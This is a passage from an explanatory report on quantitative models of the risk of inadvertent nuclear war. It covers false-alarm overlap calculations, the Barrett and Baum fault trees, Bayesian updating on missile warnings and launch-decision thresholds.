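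Marsh's table covers seven years, so the bound should be about 1.2 years, a minor error. More seriously, she defined launch on warning as requiring confirmation from the sensor site, but reported that the site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, so none would have qualified under her own definition. Even if the two cases that Hart and Goldwater traced to real objects in flight did qualify, one year would be too pessimistic an estimate of the actual wait.

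Under a launch-under-attack policy, a mistaken launch requires two simultaneous false alarms, one from the satellites and one from the radars. The alarms must indicate roughly the same launch and impact locations and overlap for at least three minutes, Marsh's minimum time for carrying out a launch order.

She calculated the wait in four steps:

1. Treat all false alarms as a single Poisson process with a rate of one a year, whichever sensor they come from.
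2. Let an alarm last as long as 30 minutes, the flight time of a land-based missile. For two alarms to overlap by three minutes, the second must begin within 27 minutes of the first.
3. The chance of this is 1 − exp(−27/525,600), because a year has 525,600 minutes. For such a small number, that is almost exactly 27/525,600, or 0.000051.
4. At one alarm a year, the expected wait is 1/0.000051, which Marsh gave as 19,467 years.

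This is again a lower bound on the wait, because the calculation includes pairs of alarms from the same kind of sensor and pairs that disagree about the attack, neither of which would satisfy the rule. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this posture if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, although she thought sabotage and the spread of nuclear weapons would raise the risk.

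For submarine missiles the window is nine minutes and the wait is 58,400 years. The wait is longer only because two alarms are less likely to fall within a shorter window. The calculation leaves out the extra pressure on a president who has almost no time to check these alarms, so the longer wait does not show that they are safer.

Sennott's estimate of seven years and Marsh's of 19,467 years come from nearly the same formula. They differ mostly because Sennott counted Missile Display Conferences, at 144 a year, while Marsh counted Threat Assessment Conferences, at one a year. The formula squares the rate, so this choice alone changes the result by a factor of about 20,700. Marsh's longer window, 27 minutes instead of 3.5, offsets part of that. For a peacetime launch, Marsh's choice is more plausible, since officers dismissed nearly all Missile Display Conferences without involving senior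 commanders. But her result then depends on the two sensors failing independently.

### One fault behind both sensors

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several safeguards assumed to be independent. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a simple example. NORAD and Strategic Air Command had several supposedly separate telephone and telegraph lines, including commercial circuits, but all of them ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor overheated and cut every line at once. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The alarm ended after commanders radioed a bomber already flying near the radar station in Greenland, and its crew contacted the station and learned there had been no attack.

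Redundancy can itself introduce such faults. Borning gives the example of the first space shuttle, which had four main flight computers running the same software and a fifth as a backup. A patch for an earlier timing error left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise properly when switched on. This fault, which existed only because there were several computers to synchronise, delayed the first launch.

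The satellites and radars in a warning system can be independent of each other and still pass their data through shared computers and communication lines. A fault in this shared equipment could make both appear to detect the same missiles. Marsh's formula does not include such faults. Sennott acknowledged that any tendency for false alarms to cluster would make overlaps more frequent, but did not estimate the effect.

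A rough estimate can keep Marsh's rate of one alarm a year and assume that, in some small share of alarms, a single fault convincingly imitates detections by both kinds of sensor. These cases don't require independent false alarms to overlap, so their rate adds to the rate of independent overlaps.

| Share of alarms in which one fault imitates both sensors | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| None | 19,467 years |
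| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,600 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 950 years |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 years |

These shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. But even at 1 in 1,000, common-cause failures would contribute nearly 20 times as much risk as independent overlaps. Marsh's figure of 19,467 years is correct for independent overlaps, but they would then add little to the total risk.

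At least two of the six Threat Assessment Conferences, those of November 1979 and June 1980, followed faults downstream of the sensors. If such faults occurred at a rate of two in seven years, they would contribute more risk than independent overlaps if more than about 1 in 5,600 got past every cross-check.

In both incidents the cross-check worked because the other command posts had their own data from the satellites and from the Pave Paws radars, which watch for submarine-launched missiles. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command changed its duty officer's instructions. The officer previously had to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of attack, but under most conditions now had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors first.

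The protection was incomplete because, according to Hart and Goldwater, data from all the other sensors went only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent on the results. Those sensors included the northern radars that would be the first to detect land-based missiles. In an apparent attack by such missiles, the other posts could check the satellite evidence for themselves but depended on NORAD for the radar evidence. Analysts would need to know how often a fault could corrupt both routes at once, which they cannot work out from the public alarm counts.

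### When time runs out

Marsh objected mainly to the last step of the deadline model. She wrote that an earlier study by Sennott and Crissey assumed automatic retaliation once an alarm had lasted past the deadline. The study defined launch on warning accordingly, as a policy under which officers treat a threat as real if they cannot rule it out, and the country launches. Marsh thought this left out the actual decision process at NORAD, where people judge the data at every step, and the president, who may refuse to launch.

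Marsh also pointed out that waiting can show whether an alarm is false. If a display predicts impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still arguing after 15, there has probably been no launch. She estimated that the deadline for a launch order is only three to six minutes before the predicted impact. A president who lets it pass would therefore learn within minutes whether the attack is real, but would risk losing missiles and command posts if it is.

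The objection is sound, but it is easy to meet. Let q be the probability that a leader launches when an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline. The rate of launches is then

r × exp(−w/y) × q

The worked example with an 11-minute decision time gives a 60% chance of a launch in a 30-day crisis if q is 1, and 0.9% if q is 0.01. No leader has been in this position during a crisis, so q is even more uncertain than the mean resolution time. Marsh expected any president with peaceful intentions to wait for the second sensor, but she was writing about peacetime. Wallace and colleagues were concerned with a crisis in which leaders might already expect an attack.

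Marsh made a similar complaint about Bernard Bereanu's model, in which warning systems trigger launch systems automatically. Her complaint holds only if a person makes the decision. If a state programmed its system to launch whenever an alarm was unresolved at the deadline, q would be 1.

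## Fault-tree estimates for the United States and Russia

The deadline model estimates the danger during a crisis. The annual probability of war also depends on how often crises happen, what can go wrong between them, and how likely a leader is to launch. In 2013 Barrett and colleagues estimated all of these and combined them in a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident into the events and conditions that must come together to cause it.

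A fault tree starts from an accident, or "top event", and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree works forward from a first event, such as a missile alarm, to its possible outcomes. Analysts brought fault trees, which come from engineering, into nuclear power safety in 1975, according to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

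### How the tree works

The fault tree's top event is a launch by either country in response to a false alarm. An OR gate is directly below it because such a launch could happen in a calm period or in a crisis.

The calm branch uses an AND gate because four conditions must all hold: there is no crisis, a false alarm reaches the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, officers promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and the leader decides to launch.

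The crisis branch ends with the same promotion and launch decision but includes more alarms. A Missile Display Conference, normally the lowest level of alarm, also counts if officers have not resolved it when the decision time runs out. Barrett and colleagues added this route because NORAD would have treated the loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack, and they thought an unresolved alarm was similar. They assumed neither country would launch on such an alarm before its decision time ran out.

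Both branches also include a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

The gates apply the two rules for Poisson processes already described. An OR gate adds the rates of its inputs, and an AND gate multiplies the alarm rate by the probability of each further condition. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) has at its core an alarm rate multiplied by three probabilities, one for each step up the chain of command.

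Leaving out terrorism, the two branches can be written like this:

calm launches per year = (1 − c) × T × s × L

crisis launches per year = c × (T + M × exp(−w/y)) × s′ × L′

Here c is the fraction of time the two countries spend in crisis. T and M are the yearly rates of false alarms at the Threat Assessment and Missile Display levels. The chance of promotion is s, and the chance that a leader then launches is L. The marks show that s and L may differ in a crisis. The term exp(−w/y) is the share of alarms that outlast the decision time, according to the deadline formula.

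Barrett and colleagues did not have a reliable value for any of these inputs, so they gave each one a probability distribution over a range of possible values. A computer drew one value for every input, calculated the annual probability of a mistaken launch, and did this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is, if the distributions are reasonable.

### The inputs

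Barrett and colleagues used a triangular distribution for the annual probability of a US-Russia crisis. It rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. The lowest value was 0, in case such crises can no longer happen. The most likely was 0.02, or one crisis in 50 years, based on the Cuban crisis of 1962. The highest was 0.06, or three in 50 years. The lowest and highest values therefore reflect judgements about what counts as a crisis and whether the Cold War is a guide to the present. Barrett and colleagues thought the distribution was probably too high.

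A crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days in the model, with every length equally likely. Thirteen days is the usual length given for the Cuban crisis, and 30 is the length of the American alert. At the average crisis length and frequency, the two countries spend about 0.16% of their time in crisis, or 14 hours a year.

The alarm rates are NORAD's yearly totals from 1977 to 1983. Each draw used one of the seven totals for Missile Display Conferences, which ranged from 43 to 255. For Threat Assessment Conferences, each draw used two a year with probability 3/7 and none with probability 4/7, matching the proportions in NORAD's table.

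Barrett and colleagues took their decision times from Wallace and colleagues and turned each set of pessimistic, best and optimistic guesses into a triangular distribution. They did the same with Sennott's resolution times of 1, 3.5 and 6 minutes. Nothing was known about what share of false alarms would look like submarine-launched missiles, so they let it range from none to all.

The figures for terrorism are weaker still. They are based on a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar asked security experts how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years. Barrett and colleagues multiplied the survey estimate by three probabilities: that the attack would be in the United States or Russia, that it would resemble a missile attack, and that officers would promote the alarm. They let each probability range from 0 to 1 and conceded that these choices were somewhat arbitrary.

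### A rule for events that have never happened

No leader has ever launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm, so L cannot be estimated from the frequency of past launches. Dividing zero launches by the number of opportunities would give a probability of zero, which is plainly overconfident with so few opportunities.

Barrett and colleagues used a standard statistical rule instead. Let p be the unknown probability of the event, and begin by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If p is the true probability, the chance of seeing no event in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Values of p that make the quiet record likelier deserve more weight, so the new distribution is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The area under that curve is 1/(n + 1), and multiplying by n + 1 makes the total probability equal 1:

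f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

The mean of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), so the average estimate is 1 in 12 after ten trials without an event and 1 in 102 after 100.

Barrett and colleagues found one case relevant to the probability of a launch in a calm period, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when President Yeltsin did not launch. With one case (n = 1), the average probability of a launch is 1/3. They found no relevant case in a crisis (n = 0), so the average there is 1/2.

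The calculation behind these figures uses no information about presidents, their advisers or their other options, so the figures are not findings about leaders. The rule gives 1/2 for any untried event, however implausible. If Norway had never fired its rocket, the figure for calm periods would also be 1/2, and a second harmless alarm of the same kind, in addition to Norway's, would have lowered it to 1/4. Barrett and colleagues said that the shortcomings of their approach might be most obvious here, and that they had left out most of the research on nuclear decision-making.

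The launch rate is proportional to the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false top-level alarm. If that probability were 1 in 100, in calm or in crisis, the model's mean estimate would fall from about 2% a year to about 0.05%, or one mistaken launch in 2,000 years.

### The estimates

| | Launch possible in calm and in crisis | Launch possible only in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median annual probability | 0.009 | 0.003 |
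| Mean annual probability | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Middle 90% of draws | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Median if one country moves its submarines away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both do | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The first column is the main case in the 2013 paper. The second is the case in which leaders would never believe a warning that came out of the blue, which is roughly what earlier authors such as Wallace and colleagues assumed.

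The mean is about twice the median in the main case because a minority of draws combine several high-risk values and produce very high probabilities. The median describes a typical draw. The mean is the right figure for anyone who accepts the inputs and wants a single probability for the coming year, since it averages over the uncertainty in those inputs. The model's estimate is therefore closer to 2% than to 0.9%. But the middle 90% of draws span a factor of 350, and Baum wrote in *New Paper*, a short announcement of the work, that it was hard to report any of the results without giving readers a false sense of precision.

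Calm periods and crises each contribute about half of the mean, although crises take up only 14 hours of an average year. Dividing the crisis mean of 0.01 by the average crisis rate of 0.027 a year gives roughly 0.4 expected mistaken launches per crisis. Barrett and colleagues rounded the crisis mean to one digit, so the exact figure could be from 0.2 to nearly 0.6. If that is too high for a repeat of the Cuban crisis, the crisis half of the estimate is too high by the same proportion.

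Terrorist attacks add little to the estimated risk, with a median rate of 0.0006 a year against 0.01 for the usual kinds of false alarm. The paper labels these as rates of top-level false alarms, but their sum is almost equal to the launch rate. If the label were right, leaders would almost never decide against launching after such an alarm, so the figures are probably launch rates sorted by cause.

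### Where the danger in a crisis comes from

In a rough calculation with the best guesses, apparent submarine missiles cause nearly all the unresolved alarms in the crisis branch. At NORAD's average of 143 Missile Display Conferences a year, each country would have about eight in a crisis of average length. If half of these looked like submarine missiles, about six of the 17 alarms in the two countries would outlast the decision time, four of them in Russia and nearly all the rest in the United States. Apparent land-based missiles would produce an unresolved alarm only once in about 18 crises.

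Most of the risk in the model comes from alarms that appear to show submarine missiles heading for Russia, for which its best estimate of the leader's decision time is zero. With no decision time, the formula counts every alarm as unresolved, but the leader also has no chance to launch before the missiles would land. The model therefore overstates the risk on the Russian side unless Russia would act on weaker evidence than the model requires or has arranged in advance for another person or an automated system to give the order.

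This also explains why moving submarines helps so much in the model. Under the proposal, which Barrett and colleagues took from earlier work by David Mosher and colleagues, each country would keep its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. If both countries did this and each believed the other had, the crisis-only median would fall by a factor of ten. If only one did, it would fall by about two-thirds. The published figures are not broken down by country, but the rough calculation suggests that moving American submarines would help more.

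The second proposal, from arms-control specialist Pavel Podvig, is for both countries to secretly take their forces off alert part of the time, so that an enemy could never know when to strike. In the model, halving the time on alert roughly halves the risk, largely because Barrett and colleagues assumed that a false alarm during a period of lowered alert could not lead to a launch.

Both proposals carry risks. A country that had promised to keep its submarines away could exploit the other's trust to launch a surprise attack from close range. If one side learned to detect when the other's forces were off alert, it would know when to strike. In their summary for general readers, Barrett and colleagues therefore asked for more analysis of how each proposal would affect other risks, including deliberate war, before it is adopted. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* makes the broader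 claim that analysts often do not know whether a proposed measure, even a cut in arsenals, would raise or lower the overall risk.

Barrett and colleagues also measured how much each input mattered, using its rank correlation with the results across the 10,000 draws. The most influential inputs were decision times, the yearly number of Threat Assessment Conferences, the share of alarms that look like submarine missiles, and the chance that a leader launches. The method compares inputs only over the ranges that the modellers chose, so an input with too narrow a range will look less important than it is.

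### Why fewer alarms barely lower the estimate

When Barrett and colleagues assumed that false alarms had been less common than NORAD's figures suggest, their estimate fell, but by less than the alarm rate did. They traced this to the zero-case rule, which they also used to estimate the chance that a Threat Assessment Conference is promoted to a Missile Attack Conference. The rule gives a higher chance of promotion when there have been fewer Threat Assessment Conferences.

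A simplified version of the calm branch shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the two countries together have a fixed number of false alarms at this level each year, officers promoted none of them during the 37-year record from 1975 to 2012, and a leader launches on a promoted alarm with probability 1/3.

| False alarms a year | Alarms in 37 years | Mean chance of promotion | Mistaken launches a year |
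|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | 1 in 76 | 0.0088 |
| 1 | 37 | 1 in 39 | 0.0085 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 1 in 9.4 | 0.0071 |

Cutting the alarms by 90% lowers the risk by only 19%, because the alarm rate nearly cancels out. If there are *a* alarms per year, the rate of promotions is *a*/(37*a* + 2), which is close to 1/37 unless *a* is very small. The calm estimate is then about 1/37 × 1/3, or 0.9% a year. It depends mainly on the length of the quiet record and on the launch probability of 1/3, and hardly at all on how many alarms NORAD counted.

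The yearly number of conferences still ranks among the most important inputs because it is zero in some draws, which leaves the calm branch with no ordinary false alarms. But a year without a conference is not good evidence that the rate is zero. If conferences happen at random, at an average rate of six every seven years, 42% of years will have none.

The rule has some logic, because if alarms really were rarer in the past, there is less evidence that officers can be trusted to stop them. But if engineers improved the sensors now, the 74 harmless alarms would still have happened, the chance of promotion would stay at 1 in 76, and reducing alarms from 2 a year to 0.2 would cut the risk by the full 90%. The test changed the past alarm rate along with the present one, so it is weak evidence about the value of better sensors. This also weakens the claim, in the summary for general readers, that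 there may still be a significant risk even with fewer alarms than in the Cold War, because the rule is much of the reason the estimate stays high when alarms are rarer.

The promotion figure also relies on a rule for events that nobody has observed, yet Barrett and colleagues treat the Norwegian rocket as an alarm that reached a Missile Attack Conference. If one alarm in 74 was promoted, the mean becomes 2/76 instead of 1/76 by the same reasoning, which would double the estimate for calm periods.

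### Russia, old data and linked inputs

The model assumes that Russia's warning system is identical to the American one, with the same alarm rates and the same three levels of conference. Barrett and colleagues had little choice, since Russia has published no such counts, but they also cite evidence of differences. According to a book on Russian forces that Podvig edited, the Russian system can issue a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, although it then applies stricter criteria and may track the target for longer than it would after a satellite detection. The book also reports that Russian doctrine allows leaders in a crisis to consider a first strike if their warning or command systems come under attack. A fault tree designed for Russia would probably include branches for radar-only warnings and for attacks on these systems.

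The American data were about 30 years old in 2013. NORAD has apparently withheld its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the lack of newer figures does not show that false alarms stopped. Barrett and colleagues cite two later mishaps as a reason for caution. In 2007 an aircraft carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles by mistake, and in 2010 launch controllers lost contact with 50 missiles for 45 minutes. Neither was a false alarm, so they cannot help to estimate the false-alarm rate, but they show that the people and machines controlling nuclear weapons still fail in surprising ways.

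The computer also drew most inputs independently, though in reality several would probably rise together. A crisis that makes officers readier to promote an alarm is also likely to make a leader readier to launch. For example, if each of these two probabilities is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, their product averages 0.25 when they vary independently and 0.34, or 36% more, when they are always high together and low together. The National Academies' follow-up report of the same title (2024) describes the usual remedy of making each probability conditional on the events before it. Barrett and colleagues did this in part by separating calm from crisis, but one crisis can be much worse than another, and their crisis branch uses the same alarm rates as peacetime.

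Barrett and colleagues expected the uniform distributions to overstate some probabilities. But the tree leaves out many ways a war could start by mistake, including any that nobody has thought of, which lowers its estimates. The researchers advised readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single value.

### The check against 37 quiet years

Barrett and colleagues tested their model against the fact that no inadvertent nuclear war has happened. If the annual probability of such a war is u, the chance of 37 years without one is (1 − u)^37, which falls to 5% when u is about 0.08. A model with a mean estimate above 8% a year would therefore fail at the usual 95% confidence level. Their model passes because its mean estimate is 2% a year.

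Thirty-seven years without an inadvertent nuclear war does little to distinguish among the model's estimates. The chance of such a record is 47% if the annual probability of war is 2% (the model's mean), 72% if it is 0.9%, and 99% if it is 0.02% (the bottom of the model's range). The record therefore only about doubles the odds of the lowest estimate relative to the mean. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that many readers would find even 8% too high to be a useful upper limit, and thought it more productive to check individual assumptions.

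They also noted that their median was close to the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes. The agreement only weakly supports their estimate, because they took their crisis probability from Hellman and the two estimates cover different sets of wars.

### Fourteen scenarios and no total

Five years later, two of the three authors joined Robert de Neufville to build a much wider model, meant to cover every way a nuclear war could begin between any nuclear-armed states. Baum and colleagues had searched the literature and found only a handful of attempts in seven decades to model or estimate the probability of nuclear war.

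Their tree has two main branches. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and deliberately strikes first. In the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The total is the sum of the two:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of serious threats × chance of a deliberate first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance of mistaken retaliation)

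The deliberate branch contains six scenarios. A conflict can begin as a conventional war in which at least one of the main belligerents has nuclear weapons, as a proxy war, or as a crisis without fighting. Each can escalate with or without the leaders intending it. The false-belief branch, which this report calls inadvertent war, contains eight scenarios. Four begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: an unauthorised detonation, a bomb built by terrorists, an accident at home, or an accident abroad. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a non-military event such as a research rocket launch, a human error, or a technical fault.

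Separating false alarms by cause helps identify how to reduce them. States hold more exercises when tensions are high, so false alarms from exercises are most likely when they are most dangerous. Governments can reduce these alarms by giving notice of exercises or cancelling provocative ones. False alarms from sunlight and research rockets do not depend on politics, and the remedy for them is better sensors.

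To go with the tree, Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents, 15 of them false alarms. They did not estimate any probabilities because that would have required too much guesswork. The list gives some idea of how often a dangerous sequence begins, but not of how close each one came to war. Historians disagree about that, and Baum and colleagues cite one study from 2014 that found many close calls and another from 2017 that found none since 1945.

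The Soviet submarine B-59 illustrates the difficulty. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov calmed the captain down, but that the crew never came close to launching the torpedo on purpose. An analyst could defend estimating the chance of nuclear use in this incident at either 1 in 3 or 1 in 1,000.

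Counting the incidents in each category would not work either. Baum and colleagues warned that they had searched some categories more thoroughly than others and had probably found a larger share of the American incidents, since the United States is more open. Some of the sorting is also doubtful. In 1966 a French bomber took off with a nuclear weapon because of a short circuit in a display screen, but the list puts this under non-military events instead of technical faults, which has only two entries. The list also classes the 1968 crash of an American nuclear bomber in Greenland, which is Danish territory, as an accident on home soil, so it has no entry for an accidental detonation on foreign soil.

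The 2013 model was limited by the same lack of knowledge about how close past alarms had come to war, but it still produced a number because the zero-case rule always gives one. The wider model gave no total. This was more cautious, but it meant the model could not be used to rank policies, as Baum and colleagues admitted.

### Later work

Barrett returned to the subject in 2016 with a report for RAND, an American research organisation, using a fault tree similar to the 2013 one. He noted that the United States did not appear to consistently use any method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

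No public fault tree seems to have replaced the 2013 estimate with one based on newer alarm data. Hellman wrote in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a detailed study of this kind holds promise for nuclear deterrence but needs much more research. Some of the newest numerical work uses forecasters' judgements instead of fault trees. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the judgements of skilled forecasters and subject experts on the probability of nuclear use, and PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) used expert forecasts to map how a war between those two countries might start.

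The National Academies thought the main difficulties in applying such methods to nuclear war were identifying the scenarios and estimating their probabilities. They saw more value in applying the methods to narrower problems, such as whether the communications in a nuclear command system work as intended. A government can test its own communication lines and count the failures, so an analyst with access to the results would not need to assume that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

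## Bayesian models of belief in an attack

A fault tree gives each decision in the chain a probability, but it does not describe what the officer or leader believes at the time. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It gives the degree of belief in an attack that a warning justifies, although real officers may believe more or less strongly than that.

### What one alarm is worth

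The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that an attack is under way divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alarm, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such an alarm during an attack divided by its probability when there is no attack.

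A hypothetical sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 readings. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.001, or 990. If the prior probability of an attack at the time of a reading is one in a million, an alarm raises that probability to only about 0.1%. A million readings would include about one real attack and 1,000 false alarms, so nearly every alarm is false even though the sensor is very good.

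A second alarm from an independent sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again. The table also includes a crisis case, in which the prior probability of an attack is one in a thousand.

| Evidence | Probability of attack, calm | Probability of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 0.001% | 1% |

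The last row assumes that the second sensor should already be able to detect the missiles. It would then detect nothing in 1% of attacks and 99.9% of the time when there is no attack, so the lack of a detection cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of about 100. Before the missiles reach the radar's field of view, the lack of a detection doesn't change the odds.

Silence can also be evidence of an attack, if it is more likely when an attack is coming than when one is not. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied Bayesian reasoning to the weeks before Pearl Harbor. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted at the time.

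The 50% probability of attack after two alarms in a calm period assumes that the sensors err independently. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 study by Ashton Carter, who thought redundant sensors very unlikely to err on the same day unless they shared a failure mode. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that also sets off the second, the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 10 instead of 990. The probability of attack after both alarms is then only 1%, rather than the 50% that an officer who assumed independence would calculate.

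### When the prior is uncertain

Nobody knows whether one in a million is the right prior. *Probabilistic interpretation of command and control signals* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) addresses this problem for the American warning system. It treats probability as a degree of belief, and its inputs are the prior probability of an attack and the sensors' two error rates. The Stanford version of the work, *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, explains that there may be so little evidence for these figures that they are "fuzzy". The question is how to represent that fuzziness within the rules of probability, and how much it should matter to a prudent decision-maker when the stakes are so high.

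In this method, the decision-maker starts with several hypotheses about the underlying situation, each of which implies a different probability of attack. After a warning, the decision-maker first updates the probabilities of the hypotheses, and then the probability of attack under each one.

For example, suppose a leader is 99% sure that relations are normal, in which case the prior probability of attack is one in a million, but allows a 1% chance that the adversary is seriously considering war, in which case it is one in a thousand. After one alarm from the sensor described above, the chance that the adversary is considering war rises from 1% to 2%. The probability of attack is then 1.1%, about eleven times what it would be without the suspicion. Nine-tenths of that probability comes from the hypothesis the leader thought unlikely. After two independent alarms, the probability of attack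 is 92%, compared with 50% without the suspicion.

For a single decision, only the average prior probability of an attack matters, and a small chance that the probability is very high can account for most of that average. How strongly a warning justifies believing in an attack therefore depends heavily on the prior, which is the least certain input. Two careful officers with the same screens could reasonably disagree about how likely an attack is.

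### Tension in place of a second sensor

In practice, NORAD handled this problem with a two-out-of-three rule, which let strategic intelligence substitute for a satellite or a radar. Bruce Blair describes the rule in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), which draws on discussions with American and Russian experts, including former Russian launch officers.

Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian prior, and the rule makes some sense under that interpretation. In the example, moving from calm to crisis raises the prior a thousandfold, almost exactly as much as an alarm from a good sensor would. One alarm in a crisis then justifies the same 50% belief in an attack as two alarms in a calm period.

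But the equivalence holds only if the tension makes an attack a thousand times likelier. If it makes an attack ten times likelier, one alarm justifies a belief of 1%, yet the rule would still give high confidence because a vote of two out of three doesn't account for how severe the tension is.

Tension also lasts much longer than a sensor fault. In calm periods, the rule produces a false report of high confidence only when both sensors err together, which happens once in a million readings if their errors are independent. Once intelligence gives a positive indication, an error by either sensor is enough, and that happens about once in 500 readings. False reports of high confidence are then about 2,000 times more likely until the crisis ends. Crises may also bring more military exercises and missile tests, which would make each alarm weaker evidence of an attack.

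The president might also count the tension twice. A president who hears that NORAD has high confidence may take this as a report about the sensors alone and then add his or her own fear of war. In the example, the crisis and one alarm justify 50%. Applying the thousandfold increase again would produce 99.9%, the belief that two independent alarms in a crisis would justify. To avoid this, NORAD would have to report what the sensors showed separately from how likely it thought an attack was beforehand.

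Russian practice may have a similar weakness. According to a book on Russian forces cited by Barrett and colleagues, once troops are on high alert, the satellite signal may matter less than usual in activating the system that carries the leaders' orders. RAND also points to crises that only one side perceives, such as the Able Archer incident of 1983. That side's prior probability of an attack rises, while its opponent sees no reason for extra care.

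Giving strategic intelligence the same weight as a radar is odd. Richard Betts argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major failures of attack warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, and less from analysts failing to detect the relevant data. A leader's mistaken view of the adversary will affect how they interpret every later alarm, whereas a faulty radar can be checked against another radar.

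### The launch threshold

Bayes' rule gives a probability of attack, but how high that probability must be to justify a launch depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let F be the loss from launching when there is no attack, and M the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. M includes only losses that an early launch would have prevented, such as missiles destroyed before they can be used. It excludes deaths from the incoming warheads unless the launch would prevent them.

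If the probability of attack is p, launching has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Launching is the less costly choice when

p > F / (F + M)

The table gives this threshold for several values of M, along with the lowest prior probability at which alarms from the example's sensors would reach the threshold.

| Cost of waiting (M) compared with a mistaken launch (F) | Launch threshold | Prior needed with one alarm | Prior needed with two independent alarms |
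|---|---|---|---|
| 1/99 as large | 99% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1/9 as large | 90% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 980,000 |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 1 in 8,900 | 1 in 8.8 million |

A leader whose forces can survive an attack loses little by waiting, so the threshold is close to 100%. A leader who expects to lose the whole arsenal, and with it any chance of retaliating, may assign M a much higher value. In the bottom row, two alarms would justify a launch even with the calm prior of one in a million.

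This is the reasoning behind launch on warning. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, supporters of the policy argued that an attack might paralyse the command system, and that retaliation would be much less effective even if it did not. The opposite remedy is to lower M. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that could survive an attack and would not have to go off "when the lights start flashing". Ford, in *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders*, recommends survivable command systems and missile defences, so that riding out a strike becomes a credible option.

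Survivable command systems raise the owner's launch threshold without obviously lowering anyone else's. The benefit of missile defences is more doubtful. An adversary who expects them to stop its retaliation after a first strike has weakened its forces has more to lose by waiting, so its own threshold may fall.

The formula also assumes that leaders weigh the consequences dispassionately. Blair (2014) reports that General Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, thought a president in a crisis would need far more will to withhold an attack than to authorise one. Butler said this even though official policy was based on being able to absorb the first wave. If he was right, presidents might launch at a lower probability of attack than their own view of the consequences would justify.

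A leader can often wait a few minutes without giving up the option to launch. In the crisis example, a satellite alarm alone gives a 50% probability of attack. Once any missiles would be within radar range, that probability would rise to 99.9% if radar detected them or fall to 1% if it did not, so there is a strong case for waiting until then. The threshold applies in full only at the deadline. For submarine-launched missiles, the deadline may come before the radar evidence.

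Blum and Paté-Cornell built a model to help intelligence analysts decide whether to issue an alert or wait for more information. In the model, a crisis moves through stages with probabilities that depend on the adversary's intentions and capabilities. As signals arrive, the model updates the probability of each stage, accounting for the credibility of their sources. The analyst then weighs the drawbacks of an alert, the harm from warning too late for the planned response, and what another period of waiting might reveal. In the Pearl Harbor case, the probabilities of particular attacks were fairly low, but the possible losses were large enough that the analysis could still have been valuable to decision-makers.

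That conclusion does not apply to a nuclear launch. Putting a harbour on alert when there is no attack loses some training, while launching when there is no attack starts a nuclear war. The same method can therefore justify an alert when the probability of attack is a few per cent and rule out a launch when it is 90%. Blum and Paté-Cornell also assume that the analyst and the decision-maker agree on how bad each outcome would be. In a warning centre they may disagree, since an officer responsible for protecting the missiles could consider their loss worse than the president does.

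### What a person can add

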